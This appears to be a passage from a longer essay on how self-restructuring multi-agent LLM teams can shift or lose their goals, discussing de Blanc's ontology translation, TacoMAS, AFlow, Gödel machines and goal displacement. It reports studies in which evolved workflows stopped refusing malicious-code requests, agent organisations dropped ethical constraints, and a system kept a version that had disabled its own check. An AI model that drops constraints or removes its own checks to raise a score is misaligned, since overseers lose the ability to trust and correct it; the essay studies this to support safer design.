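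The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they see into separate observations. An agent usually changes its ontology because the old one made a wrong prediction, but the agreement has to cover only the observations that identify the variable in question. A more serious limit is that many things people value don't even approximately meet the further condition. For example, nobody could work out what was engraved on the plaque from other observations of the spacecraft.

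De Blanc's criterion can fail completely in such a case. Suppose an agent wants a coin to show heads, and its model places the coin under a cup that nobody ever lifts. The agent can leave the coin alone or turn it over without seeing it. Its new model contains a coin that behaves in the same way. Matching heads with heads gives a perfect score, but so does matching heads with tails, because the criterion does not use the names of states. The two matchings produce exactly opposite utilities. If someone watched the coin go under the cup, there is still a right answer, but it depends on the coin's history and not on the structure of the models.

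Carbon-14 is different because neither structure nor history would settle the question. The agent may know everything about the isotope and how its programmers used the word "carbon", and find that they never had to decide whether the word covered carbon-14. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If a program could learn the right translation from a limited set of human answers to factual questions, and that translation depended on our values, where would the information about our values have come from? One reader answers that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists, but that assumption doesn't show which side carbon-14 falls on.

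The programmers' purpose may decide some of these cases. If they wanted diamonds for cutting tools, carbon-14 counts because only the chemical bonds matter. If their purpose doesn't decide a case, no translation is correct until the people whose goal it is choose one. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of acting on a weighted mixture of interpretations. To ask, the agent has to find the programmers in its new picture of the world. If its old definition of them mentioned carbon atoms, it has to translate "programmer" correctly before it can ask.

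## How new roles and links change what the goal refers to

The repair team's task prompt includes instructions to fix the bug and preserve the public interface, but not how to tell when the work is finished, so the team also needs a working definition of success. Designers often define success in terms of the team's own parts, such as "approved by the reviewer" or "all subtasks closed". Changing those parts can then change which patches count as a success, even if the task prompt stays the same.

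### Success conditions that mention roles

In *Reflection*, a tutorial for Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit, a coder agent writes a program and a reviewer agent comments on it. The coder publishes its result only if the reviewer's reply has the word APPROVE in the right field, and otherwise it revises the program for another review. In the sample run, the user asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. The first draft does this, and the reviewer agrees that it is correct. But the reviewer's role prompt also mentions efficiency and safety, and the reviewer asks for a check that the input is a list of whole numbers. The coder adds the check, and the reviewer approves.

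Given a list containing 2, 4 and 1.5, the first draft returns 6 and the second stops with an error. The user's request doesn't determine which is better, so the reviewer had to decide. If a redesign had removed the word "safety" from the reviewer's prompt, the reviewer might well have accepted the first draft.

*Feedback Loop*, part of the documentation for a similar toolkit called AG2, describes a drafter and a reviewer whose work ends when either the reviewer uses an approval tool, which sets a flag called "done", or the team reaches a limit of ten turns. "Done" therefore means that the agent in the reviewer role has used the approval tool.

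### What each operation does

Merging two roles can turn two requirements into one judgement. In version A, a patch had to meet both the tester's standard and the reviewer's. A single agent that considers tests and interface together might approve a patch that changes the interface slightly because it does very well on the tests. Version B's verifier ignores the interface altogether, but a merger could change the standard even if the new prompt kept every word of the two old ones.

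Splitting a role can leave gaps. Suppose a meta-agent replaces the reviewer with two reviewers, one that compares function names and one that compares function inputs. No reviewer compares the outputs anymore, so a patch that changes the format of every date could be "approved by all reviewers", even though that condition sounds stricter than before. "All subtasks closed" has the same weakness, because it covers only the subtasks the planner listed.

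The effect of deleting a role depends on how someone worded the condition. If it is "the reviewer has approved", no patch can meet it once the reviewer has gone. AG2's loop would run to its ten-turn limit, and a program that shipped the last draft anyway would be shipping unapproved work. If the condition is "every reviewer has approved", deleting the last reviewer makes it true of every patch. (Programming languages generally follow logicians here. In Python, for example, `all([])` is true.)

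Rerouting messages can change what an approval refers to. Microsoft's reviewer receives the user's request along with the code, so "correct" means correct for that request. If a redesign sent it the planner's description of a subtask instead, "correct" would mean correct for the subtask, even though the reviewer's role prompt would be the same. An approval can also refer to an outdated version of the program if the coder keeps editing after the reviewer approves it.

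Hiding information has a similar effect. MANTA, the system by Huang and colleagues that reorganises teams during a task, can control whether an agent receives full reports or summaries. A reviewer that sees only the coder's note "interface unchanged" approves a description of the patch rather than the patch itself, but the log will contain the word "approved" in either case.

A redesign can also change which agent decides when the work is finished, and therefore what standard the work must meet. If the planner takes over this decision from the reviewer, and the planner's role prompt stresses the deadline, the planner may accept a patch that is on time but only nearly right.

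### A team that rewires itself

*TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restructures a team of agents while the team works on a single question. The team starts with a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector. In every round, a separate language-model judge scores each agent's contribution from 0 to 1, and the agents use this feedback in the next round. The system also scores the team's answer. After every second round, if that score is below a threshold, a meta-agent can replace up to two agents and add or remove up to four links. The work ends when the answer's score reaches the threshold, after ten rounds, or when the meta-agent stops it.

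The meta-agent is prompted to look for missing evidence, consider removing any agent that scored below 0.2, and split any agent handling more than two sub-goals. It should also give each piece of evidence a route to the agent that writes the final answer, and it may not delete that agent.

The meta-agent writes the goals of the agents it adds. Every agent's prompt has a space for a role, a goal and a constraint, but the form the meta-agent fills in to describe a new agent has fields only for role, goal and tools. The published prompts don't show where a new agent's constraint comes from. The meta-agent could supply one later through its feedback, but it doesn't have to. A requirement such as "don't change the public interface" could easily get lost at this point.

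In one case, the team had to find out whether the software company Workday reports a gross or a net retention metric (two ways of measuring how much revenue a company keeps from existing customers). The first team kept citing secondary sources. The meta-agent then made four changes:

1. It replaced the calculator with a researcher.
2. It replaced the searcher with a second researcher.
3. It replaced the second researcher with an agent that searched for primary filings.
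4. It replaced that agent with one that searched only for 10-K and 10-Q filings, the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies submit to their regulator.

The team finally found the statement in a 10-K, and the verifier accepted the answer.

The question stayed the same, but the team went from looking for any source that mentioned the metric to looking for two kinds of official document. In this case the narrower search led to the answer. But another company might give its retention figures only in a letter to shareholders, and a team with this final structure might conclude that the company doesn't report any, because the team would now take "reports" to mean "states in a 10-K or 10-Q".

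Removing a role does not always remove its function. Another question was how far the chip maker Micron's profit margin was above or below the company's forecast. The meta-agent deleted the calculator as irrelevant and added a researcher, but the new team still found both figures and did the subtraction.

The restructuring seems to have improved benchmark accuracy. TacoMAS was more accurate than 20 other systems on all four benchmarks, though some of the gain may have come from running the meta-agent on a stronger model than the other agents. It is less clear what counted as success while a team was working. The judge's prompts that Xu and colleagues list include one for marking answers against a rubric, but they don't make clear whether the score used to decide when a team should stop came from the benchmark's own rubric. If it did, an outside standard limited how far the team's measure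 of success could move, and it also gave TacoMAS help that a user's question would not provide.

### Why scores can remove a check

A role meant to raise objections is especially likely to look useless. The judge in TacoMAS is told to give 0 for "no useful signal" and 1 for a decisive contribution. A reviewer that reads a sound patch and finds nothing wrong has done its job, but a judge could easily score it below 0.2. In TacoMAS the damage would last for only one question, because the system clears its memory before the next. Other systems also remove agents based on performance. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPTSwarm, which adjusts the links between agents according to unit-test results and deactivates agents that perform badly.

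Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, estimate a role's contribution by leaving it out:

credit = score with the role − score without the role.

Version A's reviewer would get no credit for protecting the time-zone setting, because no test uses it. The reviewer's credit would be negative if its objections stopped the team from finishing some repairs.

Unrestricted editing can remove roles a team needs, so Ge and Guo's system keeps an edit only if it raises the score and preserves five "contracts". These require the team to still have the necessary kinds of expertise, agents that can exchange messages, a way to check its work, one protected agent that gives the final answer, and the correct format for that answer.

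The move from version A to version B could satisfy all five contracts. Version B has a verifier and a final decision, and its patches have the same format. Only the contract about expertise could block the move, and only if someone had listed interface checking as a required kind of expertise. The contracts guarantee that some agent checks the work, but not what it checks for. When Ge and Guo switched off the protection of essential roles, their system's score fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. That small drop offers the repair team little reassurance, because losing a check doesn't lower a benchmark score if the benchmark doesn't measure what was being checked.

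### Version A's goal in version B's terms

De Blanc's translation method can quantify this change. All the numbers for the repair team are invented. Suppose version A's goal gives a patch the value 1 if the tests pass and the reviewer approves, and 0 otherwise. Version B has only two states for a patch, "verified" and "not verified", and its verifier approves exactly the patches that pass the tests.

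To connect the two, the company takes 100 patches that passed the tests and runs the old reviewer on them. It approves 70. So the map φ takes "verified" to "tests pass and reviewer approves" with probability 0.7, and to "tests pass and reviewer rejects" with probability 0.3. The value of a verified patch by the old goal is

*U*₁(verified) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

| State in version B | What it maps to in version A | Value by the old goal | Value in version B |
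|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | tests pass and reviewer approves (0.7), or tests pass and reviewer rejects (0.3) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Not verified | tests fail | 0 | 0 |

If the team can only choose between a verified patch and an unverified one, both goals favour the verified patch, so the difference between them has no effect. The difference matters if the team can also pass a bug to a human engineer, whose patches would satisfy the old reviewer 80 percent of the time. Under the old goal, calling the engineer is worth 0.8 and shipping a verified patch is worth 0.7. Under Version B's goal, the verified patch is already a complete success, so calling the engineer would gain nothing.

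The value of 0.7 also depends on which patches the coder writes. Suppose 75 of the 100 patches were careful repairs and 25 were quick ones, and the reviewer would approve 90 percent of the careful repairs and 10 percent of the quick ones. That gives 67.5 + 2.5 = 70 expected approvals. Quick repairs pass as easily as careful ones under version B, so later redesigns may favour them. If the proportions reverse, expected approvals fall to 22.5 + 7.5 = 30. A verified patch is then worth only 0.3 by the old goal, although its value under version B is still 1.

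The real figure for some software projects may be lower than 0.7. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches by AI agents. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some failed to solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The agents ran on models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so this result may not apply to a current team with a reviewer.

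METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. The unadjusted figure belongs in φ if the old goal was to get an actual reviewer's approval, but the adjusted figure is closer if the goal was to write patches that deserve approval.

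### Where the analogy breaks down

In de Blanc's example, both models describe the same corridor, which always had five cells, though the agent had wrongly believed it had four. Versions A and B are different teams. The meta-agent removed version A's reviewer, which changed the team itself rather than correcting a mistake about it.

Once the reviewer has gone, "approved by the reviewer" could mean several things:

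- If it means the reviewer's actual approval, no new patch can have it, and every new patch is worth 0.
- If it means the approval that the old reviewer would have given, a verified patch is worth 0.7.
- If it means approval by whichever agent now does the approving, a verified patch is worth 1.

The same problem arises when a law requires the county surveyor's signature and the county abolishes the post. The county can name a successor, but the successor may have different standards.

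The calculation above used the approval that the old reviewer would have given. De Blanc's own criterion would probably lead to the reading in which a verified patch is worth 1, because it matches states by their place in the structure and ignores their labels. In version A, an approved patch ships and a rejected patch goes back to the coder. In version B, a verified patch ships, so the closest match for "verified" is "approved", and nothing would appear to have changed after the translation. The company could get the figure of 0.7 only by consulting the old reviewer.

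Ignoring labels is reasonable for the cells of a corridor, but the name of a role is part of the text that a language model reads. In TacoMAS, each agent's prompt begins with the name of its role. An agent called "verifier" might become more lenient if a redesign renamed it "release manager" and changed nothing else. (The effect may often be small, as it was for the choice of personas in Riedl's guessing game.)

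Restructuring can also replace the sensors and motors that de Blanc holds fixed. Version A observes whether the tests pass and whether the interface has changed, which gives four possible signals for each patch. Version B observes only the test result, which gives two. In de Blanc's formula, the matrix *A*₀φ would have four rows and *A*₁ would have two, so the formula couldn't compare them. The company could merge the four signals into two by test result, but that would discard the information about the interface, which is where the two versions differ. Similarly, giving the coder permission to release patches adds an action that the old model didn't include.

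Making the team part of its own model of the world would not rescue the analogy, because the team could then choose whether to restructure, whereas de Blanc's agent can't decide how long the corridor is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent embedded in its environment has to reason about itself as a physical system made of parts that can change. A team that did so could judge a redesign by its current goal before carrying it out. It would foresee that version B's patches are worth 0.7 on average, while every patch version A ships is worth 1, and it might keep the reviewer even if that meant shipping fewer patches.

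The ability to choose also creates a risk. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that highly intelligent systems will change their goals to something easier to achieve. The repair team's meta-agent could replace "pass the tests and satisfy the reviewer" with the easier "pass the tests" just by keeping whichever version scores higher, even if it isn't searching for an easier goal.

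### Perhaps only a proxy changed

A sceptic could reply that the goal never moved, because the user still wants the bug fixed and the interface preserved. On this view, the reviewer's approval was only evidence that a patch had achieved this, and version B relies on weaker evidence.

This is true of the user whenever the task prompt was specific enough to decide the case. If a patch deletes the time-zone setting and customers' programs stop working, the user would have called that a failure before the redesign and still would.

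But the user's intentions don't determine what version B steers toward. The sceptic is also right about the team if the team treats approval as evidence of something else. In that case, if the team learns that the evidence was misleading because a verified patch broke customers' programs, it should withdraw the patch or check the next one more carefully. If it understands the problem and could act on it, but keeps shipping such patches, it is steering toward verification itself.

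The sceptic's reply is weaker when the user's words didn't cover a case and the reviewer had been deciding it. For example, the company may never have considered whether the public interface includes functions that customers use but the manual omits, while version A's reviewer always protected them. The reviewer's decisions may then be the only thing that determined whether "public interface" included those functions. METR's maintainers also applied standards that a bug report usually leaves out, such as a project's coding conventions. METR warns that these standards may shift as agents write and review more code, which would change what "good enough to merge" means even if nobody redesigned anything.

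Sometimes the approval is part of what the user wants. For example, a bank might require a second, independent sign-off on every change to its software. If a redesign removes that sign-off, the result is a failure no matter how good the code is.

### Distinguishing a shifted referent from a changed subgoal or an error

To find out what a redesign has changed, the company could take a patch that the old version would have rejected but the new version accepts. It could then give the new version all the relevant facts about the patch, without telling it which verdict to reach, and see how it responds.

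| Diagnosis | What the redesign changed | What the team does with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted referent | which outcomes count as success | accepts the patch as before |
| Changed subgoal | a step towards the same outcome | abandons the step if it no longer serves that outcome |
| Plain error | what the team believes about the patch | rejects the patch |

As with the earlier interventions, the company should repeat the test on several patches and make sure the new version can act on the facts, for example by sending the patch back.

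The result for version B depends on how the verifier works. If it is a language model that can see the task prompt, it may reject the patch when told that customers use the time-zone setting. In that case, the redesign caused an error by removing the comparison of interfaces. If the model understands the facts and still approves the patch because the tests pass, the goal's referent has shifted. If the verifier is a line of code that reads only the test results, it can't process these facts, so the company has to check whether any other part of the team responds to them.

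In the Workday case, an experimenter could give the final team a reliable letter to shareholders that states the retention metric. If the team accepts the letter as an answer, searching the 10-K and 10-Q filings was only a subgoal. If the team accepts the letter is genuine but still insists the company doesn't report the metric, "reports" now refers to something narrower than it did at the start.

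Some teams would correct an error if they knew about it, but their topology blocks the necessary information. In everyday use, such a team may behave just like one whose referent has shifted, but the test helps the company decide what to repair. The company can restore the missing link if the team lacked information, but it has to change the standard if the team had the information and accepted the patch anyway.

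A change in what the goal refers to can also be an improvement. Suppose version A's reviewer relied on an outdated manual, and a later version takes its list of public functions from the code. The later version may accept patches that the old reviewer would have rejected because they remove a function that is no longer part of the interface. The old reviewer's verdicts would then be a poor standard for φ, and the company would learn more by checking which functions its customers' programs use.

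## When a rewrite moves the goal from one part to another

After a redesign, "the public interface" may mean the same thing to the repair team as before, but a different part of the team may now decide whether the interface survives. The goal then has the same referent but a different carrier. The company might not notice for months, because the old and new versions can ship identical patches. It finds out when an edit has no effect, such as when an engineer adds a function to the list in the reviewer's role prompt but no agent in the current version reads that prompt.

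### From a veto to a vote

In version A, the reviewer blocks every quick patch that deletes the time-zone setting, but these patches all ship if the company tells the reviewer to check only spelling. If the coder writes such a patch in 60 percent of attempts, that one edit raises the rate from 0 to 60 percent. (The numbers for the repair team are again invented.)

The move from version A to version B kept one agent in charge of approval and changed what it checked. In version C, no single agent is in charge. Suppose its three coders have to choose between a quick patch and a careful one, and each votes for the quick patch with probability 0.6. If they vote independently, the quick patch wins with probability

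0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The company could tell one coder to always vote for the careful patch. It could also change the voting rule so that a patch ships only if all three coders vote for it, and a human engineer takes over when they disagree. The table gives the probability that the quick patch ships.

| Change to version C | Coders vote independently | Coders always agree unless told otherwise |
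|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.6 |
| One coder always votes for the careful patch | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| All three votes required | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 |

When the coders vote independently, the voting rule matters more than one coder's instructions. But three coders that run the same model with the same role prompt will probably agree most of the time. If they always agree, rewriting one coder's instructions changes nothing, because the other two outvote it. The stricter rule changes nothing either, because the vote is already unanimous. An experimenter who changed them one at a time would conclude that neither carried the goal, although changing both stops the quick patch completely. It would be simpler to change something all three coders share, such as their role prompt or the model they run on.

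A redesign can also move a goal by giving an existing piece of text more authority. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, describe how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a rule of the workflow. They distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", which is permission for a stored item to influence a later decision. For example, a coder on the repair team might write in the log that few customers use time zones. The note does little harm in the log, but a meta-agent might then copy it into the coders' role prompts because teams with that sentence finish more repairs. The sentence would then help steer the team, though nobody at the company decided that time zones were unimportant. Chen and colleagues say that an update's success is evidence that it is useful but does not authorize its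 wider use.

### A coding workflow that refused less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest thing to an experiment on the move from A to C. They used AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of language-model calls, to improve a workflow for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The starting workflow made a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After 20 rounds, they took the version that did best on the HumanEval test set. In that version, the model wrote three separate solutions, and a further call, the ensemble node, picked one. Accuracy on a validation set had risen from 81.6 to 93.3 percent.

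They then gave both workflows the 160 requests for malicious code in a safety test called RedCode-Gen, which had played no part in the search. The counts in this table follow from their percentages:

| Workflow | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 58 (36.3%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Evolved by AFlow | 9 (5.6%) | 133 (83.1%) |
| Evolved, with a safety instruction in the ensemble node | 21 (13.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |

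Nothing in the evolved workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues attribute the result to the ensemble node, which they think amplifies unsafe behaviour by choosing the most detailed solution even when it is also the most harmful. They support this with one example, a request for a program that sends spam from a network of hijacked computers. Two of the three drafts only printed a message that they had contacted the server that controls the network. The third included code to connect to the server and receive commands, and the ensemble node picked it as the most consistent with the program's description.

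This example shows how an ensemble node can make a harmful answer worse, but it can't show how 49 refusals disappeared. All three drafts complied with the request, so the node had no refusal to pass over.

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation only by adding the safety instruction in the last row of the table, which told the ensemble node to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. This recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals. The node may have had few refusals to choose from, or it may have followed the instruction poorly, and each would need a different fix. They describe the instruction as a patch that someone can add only after noticing the problem, because it is hard to predict which nodes a search will create.

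### Lost, outvoted or never part of the goal

There are at least three ways to describe what happened to the refusals. The model may have stopped refusing once the workflow presented the requests differently, in which case the constraint was lost before any drafts reached the ensemble node. Some drafts may still have been refusals, and the node may have picked others. Or refusing may never have been part of the system's goal, in which case the search removed nothing from it.

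A rough calculation gives some support to the idea that the node picked a draft that complied whenever there was one. If each draft were independently a refusal with the original probability of 0.363, all three would be refusals with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent, which is close to the observed 5.6 percent. A node that followed the majority would have refused about 30 percent of the time. But independence is doubtful, because the three drafts came from one model answering the same request, with a setting that makes its answers vary little.

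Another result from the same paper suggests that the ensemble node does not fully explain the drop in refusals. When Shao and colleagues gave the same model a growing memory of past tasks instead of a new workflow, its refusal rate fell from 46.3 to 11.9 percent. Refusals can therefore fall sharply without any vote or selection between drafts. The two set-ups' refusal rates differed by ten percentage points before any evolution, so how often the model refused already depended on the program around it.

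The experiment could distinguish the first two descriptions fairly easily if someone saved the three drafts for each request and counted the refusals among them. They could also replace the ensemble node with a random choice, which would make the workflow's refusal rate equal the average rate among the drafts.

Whether refusing was ever part of the system's goal depends on whether "the system" means the search or the starting workflow. The search had no such goal, because it scored workflows on ordinary programming problems, and a tendency to refuse malware requests did not raise a workflow's score. The starting workflow refused some harmful requests, so it had at least a weak constraint, although more than half of the attacks succeeded.

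A hand-designed organisation provides a clearer example of a constraint that remains in one agent but stops affecting the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model with teams of agents running the same model. Most of the 12 tasks asked a simulated consulting firm for a business proposal, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits, in a situation where American companies had faced legal action. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on without holding a vote. A refusal that would have ended the job for a single agent therefore only removed one contributor from the organisation.

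This kind of exclusion explains only part of the difference. With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals by single agents scored 2.92 points higher than those by organisations on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal. They attribute much of the rest to agents that worked on narrow parts of a problem and dropped constraints that applied to the whole. In the consulting firm, changing which agents could email each other barely changed the scores, so how the work was divided may have mattered more than how the agents were connected.

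Splitting a job between two agents doesn't always weaken a constraint. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave 49 harmful tasks to six models, first to one agent and then to a pair in which one agent could delegate the task to another running the same model:

| Model | Single agent complies fully | Second agent in the pair carries out its instruction fully |
|---|---|---|
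| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

Either agent in a pair can refuse and stop the task, so one would expect pairs to do less harm than single agents, as they did with Claude and Kimi. (AFlow's three drafts have the opposite effect, since one that complies can be enough.) The increases for the other four models suggest that an agent's position affects its willingness to refuse, but two features of the experiment make them hard to interpret. First, the delegating agent's prompt pressured it to complete the task, while the single agent's did not. Second, "fully" refers to the instruction the second agent received, which the first had often made harmless. GPT-5 passed on the harmful intent in only 2 percent of tasks, so much of its 36.7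 percent may be harmless work. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because it passed on the harmful intent in 65.3 percent of tasks.

Nobody seems to have repeated the AFlow experiment in 2026, so its finding still depends on one search with one model, which is now old. Several newer studies examine related questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests the effects of evolving memory and tools but not workflows. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports that agents that saved reusable skills did more harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 settings and were more useful on harmless tasks in 15.

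Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (*SEABench*, 2026) criticise the earlier work for comparing agents before and after evolution without showing that evolution caused the failures. They pair each evolving personal assistant with one that cannot change, and ask a judge whether a failure can be traced to a particular update. Their method searches for tasks on which the evolved assistant fails and the fixed one doesn't, so it can show that such failures exist but not how common they are. It covers changes to instructions, memory and tools, but not to the links between agents.

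### Goal displacement in human organisations

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in offices in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". He called it displacement of goals when following the rules, at first a means, becomes an end in itself. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of residence in the United States, though he had spent that time at an American base on an American expedition.

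Merton's officials changed what counted as a good decision but still made the decision themselves, so this is closer to a changed referent than a changed carrier. The same would be true of the repair team if its reviewer rejected a harmless patch because a form was incomplete.

Charles Perrow's 1961 article "The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations" comes closer to the move from A to C. Perrow distinguishes an organisation's official goals, which appear in its charter and public statements, from its operative goals, which one has to infer from its actual policies. He argues that the operative goals depend on which group dominates the organisation. In a hospital, that group might be the doctors, the administrators, or the trustees, who raise money and keep the community's support. Doctors may use their control to pursue high technical standards and research, while administrators may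 care more about budgets, but the charter's promise of care for the sick can stay the same whichever group dominates.

The task prompt is the repair team's official goal in Perrow's sense, and version C changes who dominates. But a hospital's trustees usually know when they are losing control to the doctors, and they can complain or resign. A reviewer that a meta-agent has deleted can't object, and the coders that replace it may have no record that it existed. The causes of goal displacement also differ. Merton's officials held on to rules partly because their training and careers rewarded caution, whereas a meta-agent can displace a goal in one night by keeping the highest-scoring design.

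### Rewrites that need a proof

One way to hold a goal in place is to demand a proof before any change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical computer program that can rewrite all of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its usual goal is to maximise

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

the total reward it can expect between the present moment *t* and the end of its life at *T*, given its current state and surroundings.

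The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a routine that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the starting code, the surroundings and the utility function *u*. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. The utility of leaving the program unchanged includes the chance of finding something better later, so the machine doesn't automatically accept the first small improvement.

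The machine may replace its proof searcher, along with the axioms that contain *u*, if it can prove that this raises *u*, so the goal has no fixed location. After enough rewrites, it might reside in quite different code. Each rewrite has to satisfy the utility function in force before it, so the goal can move without redirecting the system, at least if the axioms are true.

This does little to protect the referent. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the machine's memory are both 1. Only outside inputs can change those bits. The machine can prove things about them, but the axiom doesn't specify what the programmers wanted them to indicate. If the company's hidden tests set the bits, and no hidden test uses the time-zone setting, a proof that deleting the reviewer raises the reward could be correct.

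The proof requirement also makes the machine much less likely to change. It has to ignore any improvement it can't prove within its limits of time and memory, and Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements about its own future have no proof at all. For the repair team, the axioms would need to describe how a language model responds to a new role prompt. Nobody can write such axioms, so a team that followed this rule would presumably remain version A forever. The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmark scores instead of proofs, which let it change but also keep the version that had disabled its own check.

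### Judging a new goal by the old one

In "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents", Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent that can change its utility function will choose to keep it. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account how a change would affect its later behaviour.

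Suppose the repair team can choose between staying as version A and becoming version B. On the next 100 bugs, version A would ship 60 patches, all of which pass the tests and preserve the interface. Version B would ship 80, and 56 of these would preserve the interface. The team's choice depends on how it values the two futures:

| How the team values a future | Stay as version A | Become version B | Result |
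|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have at that time | 60 | 80 | switches |
| By its present goal, assuming it will go on behaving as it does now | 60 | 60 | has no preference |
| By its present goal, allowing for how it will behave after the change | 60 | 56 | stays |

A team with no preference is also unsafe, because it might switch by accident or for a trivial reason.

According to the argument, an agent keeps its utility function because it judges any replacement by the function it already has. This assumes an idealised agent that can choose any behaviour, and such an agent would combine version B's speed with version A's goal. A meta-agent that has to choose between two finished designs may not have that option. If version B shipped 90 patches and 63 of them preserved the interface, switching to it would score better under the present goal, but the reviewer would be gone by the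 next redesign.

The team also has no single part that acts as a utility function. The company could imitate one by having the old reviewer judge the patches written by each proposed new version of the team. This would protect the reviewer's standard, whichever part enforces it later, but not the referent if the old reviewer's information goes out of date. Everitt and colleagues define utility over the agent's history of actions and percepts, so their result doesn't guarantee that the percepts keep the same meaning.

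### Tests that go out of date

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system keeps its old test results after the meaning of success has changed. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check permissions before acting. To save time, a program might store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only if the user's access token had a new version number. This was safe until the experimenters introduced delegated permission, which someone higher up could withdraw without changing the version number, so the stored result was no longer reliable.

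The search kept an archive of programs and their scores. When it continued to use the old scores, it selected an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. When the experimenters updated the scores, in all 48 runs it selected a program that was correct on the main tests, but three of these programs were unsafe on a separate set of tests.

In another comparison, covering 72 runs, the experimenters could apply the new tests to the program that the model edited next, to the program that ran, or to both. Testing only the program to be edited left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Testing only the program that ran left none on the main tests and 2 on the separate ones. A company that wants to keep its goal through a redesign should therefore apply its current standard to the version it is about to use, whatever it does with the versions it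 is still developing.

The system also needs a rule for when every version fails. Many systems keep the current program if no replacement passes, as the Gödel machine does when it finds no proof. Zhang and colleagues had 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left it unsafe in all 14, while returning to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety in all 14. If the original fails too, the system can pause. These checks protect the standard the system uses to choose what to run. If the referent changes, the checks stay up to date only if someone notices the change and rewrites the tests.

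### Goal records outside the agents

The company could keep a written record of the goal that the agents can read but not freely edit, instead of relying on scores. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, propose recording each goal's source, priority, constraints and completion criteria, along with who may change it and how far their authority extends. A system could then detect conflicting goals and unauthorised changes. They haven't tested the proposal as a whole, but their survey describes some working parts, such as a program that checks an agent's proposed changes against its role's permissions before they take effect.

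For the repair team, the record would contain the clause about the public interface, name the company as its source, and prevent a meta-agent from dropping it. This protects the task prompt as a carrier of the goal, but only if some other part of the system acts on the record. Version C could keep a copy of the clause while its coders voted for patches that violated it. Shao and colleagues' checklist for deploying such systems has a similar gap. It calls for human review of any attempt to change fundamental goals or safety constraints, but replacing version A with version C changes only the division of labour. A reviewer would have to check how each edit to the topology affects the goal, even if the edit doesn't mention a goal.

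Of these proposals, only the record is meant to protect the referent directly. Feng and colleagues point out that agents can disagree about what counts as completion or sufficient evidence, and recommend shared definitions that programs can read. They add that consistent definitions don't guarantee factual correctness, so the definitions also need to be connected to observations and test results. They would also check the effects of proposed changes to a definition and keep old versions so that people could reverse a mistake.

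For this to work well, the company should write a completion criterion that doesn't mention roles a redesign can remove. "Every customer program that ran before the patch still runs after it" means the same thing in versions A, B and C. But this criterion can guide the team only if a part that runs those programs can also stop a patch from shipping.
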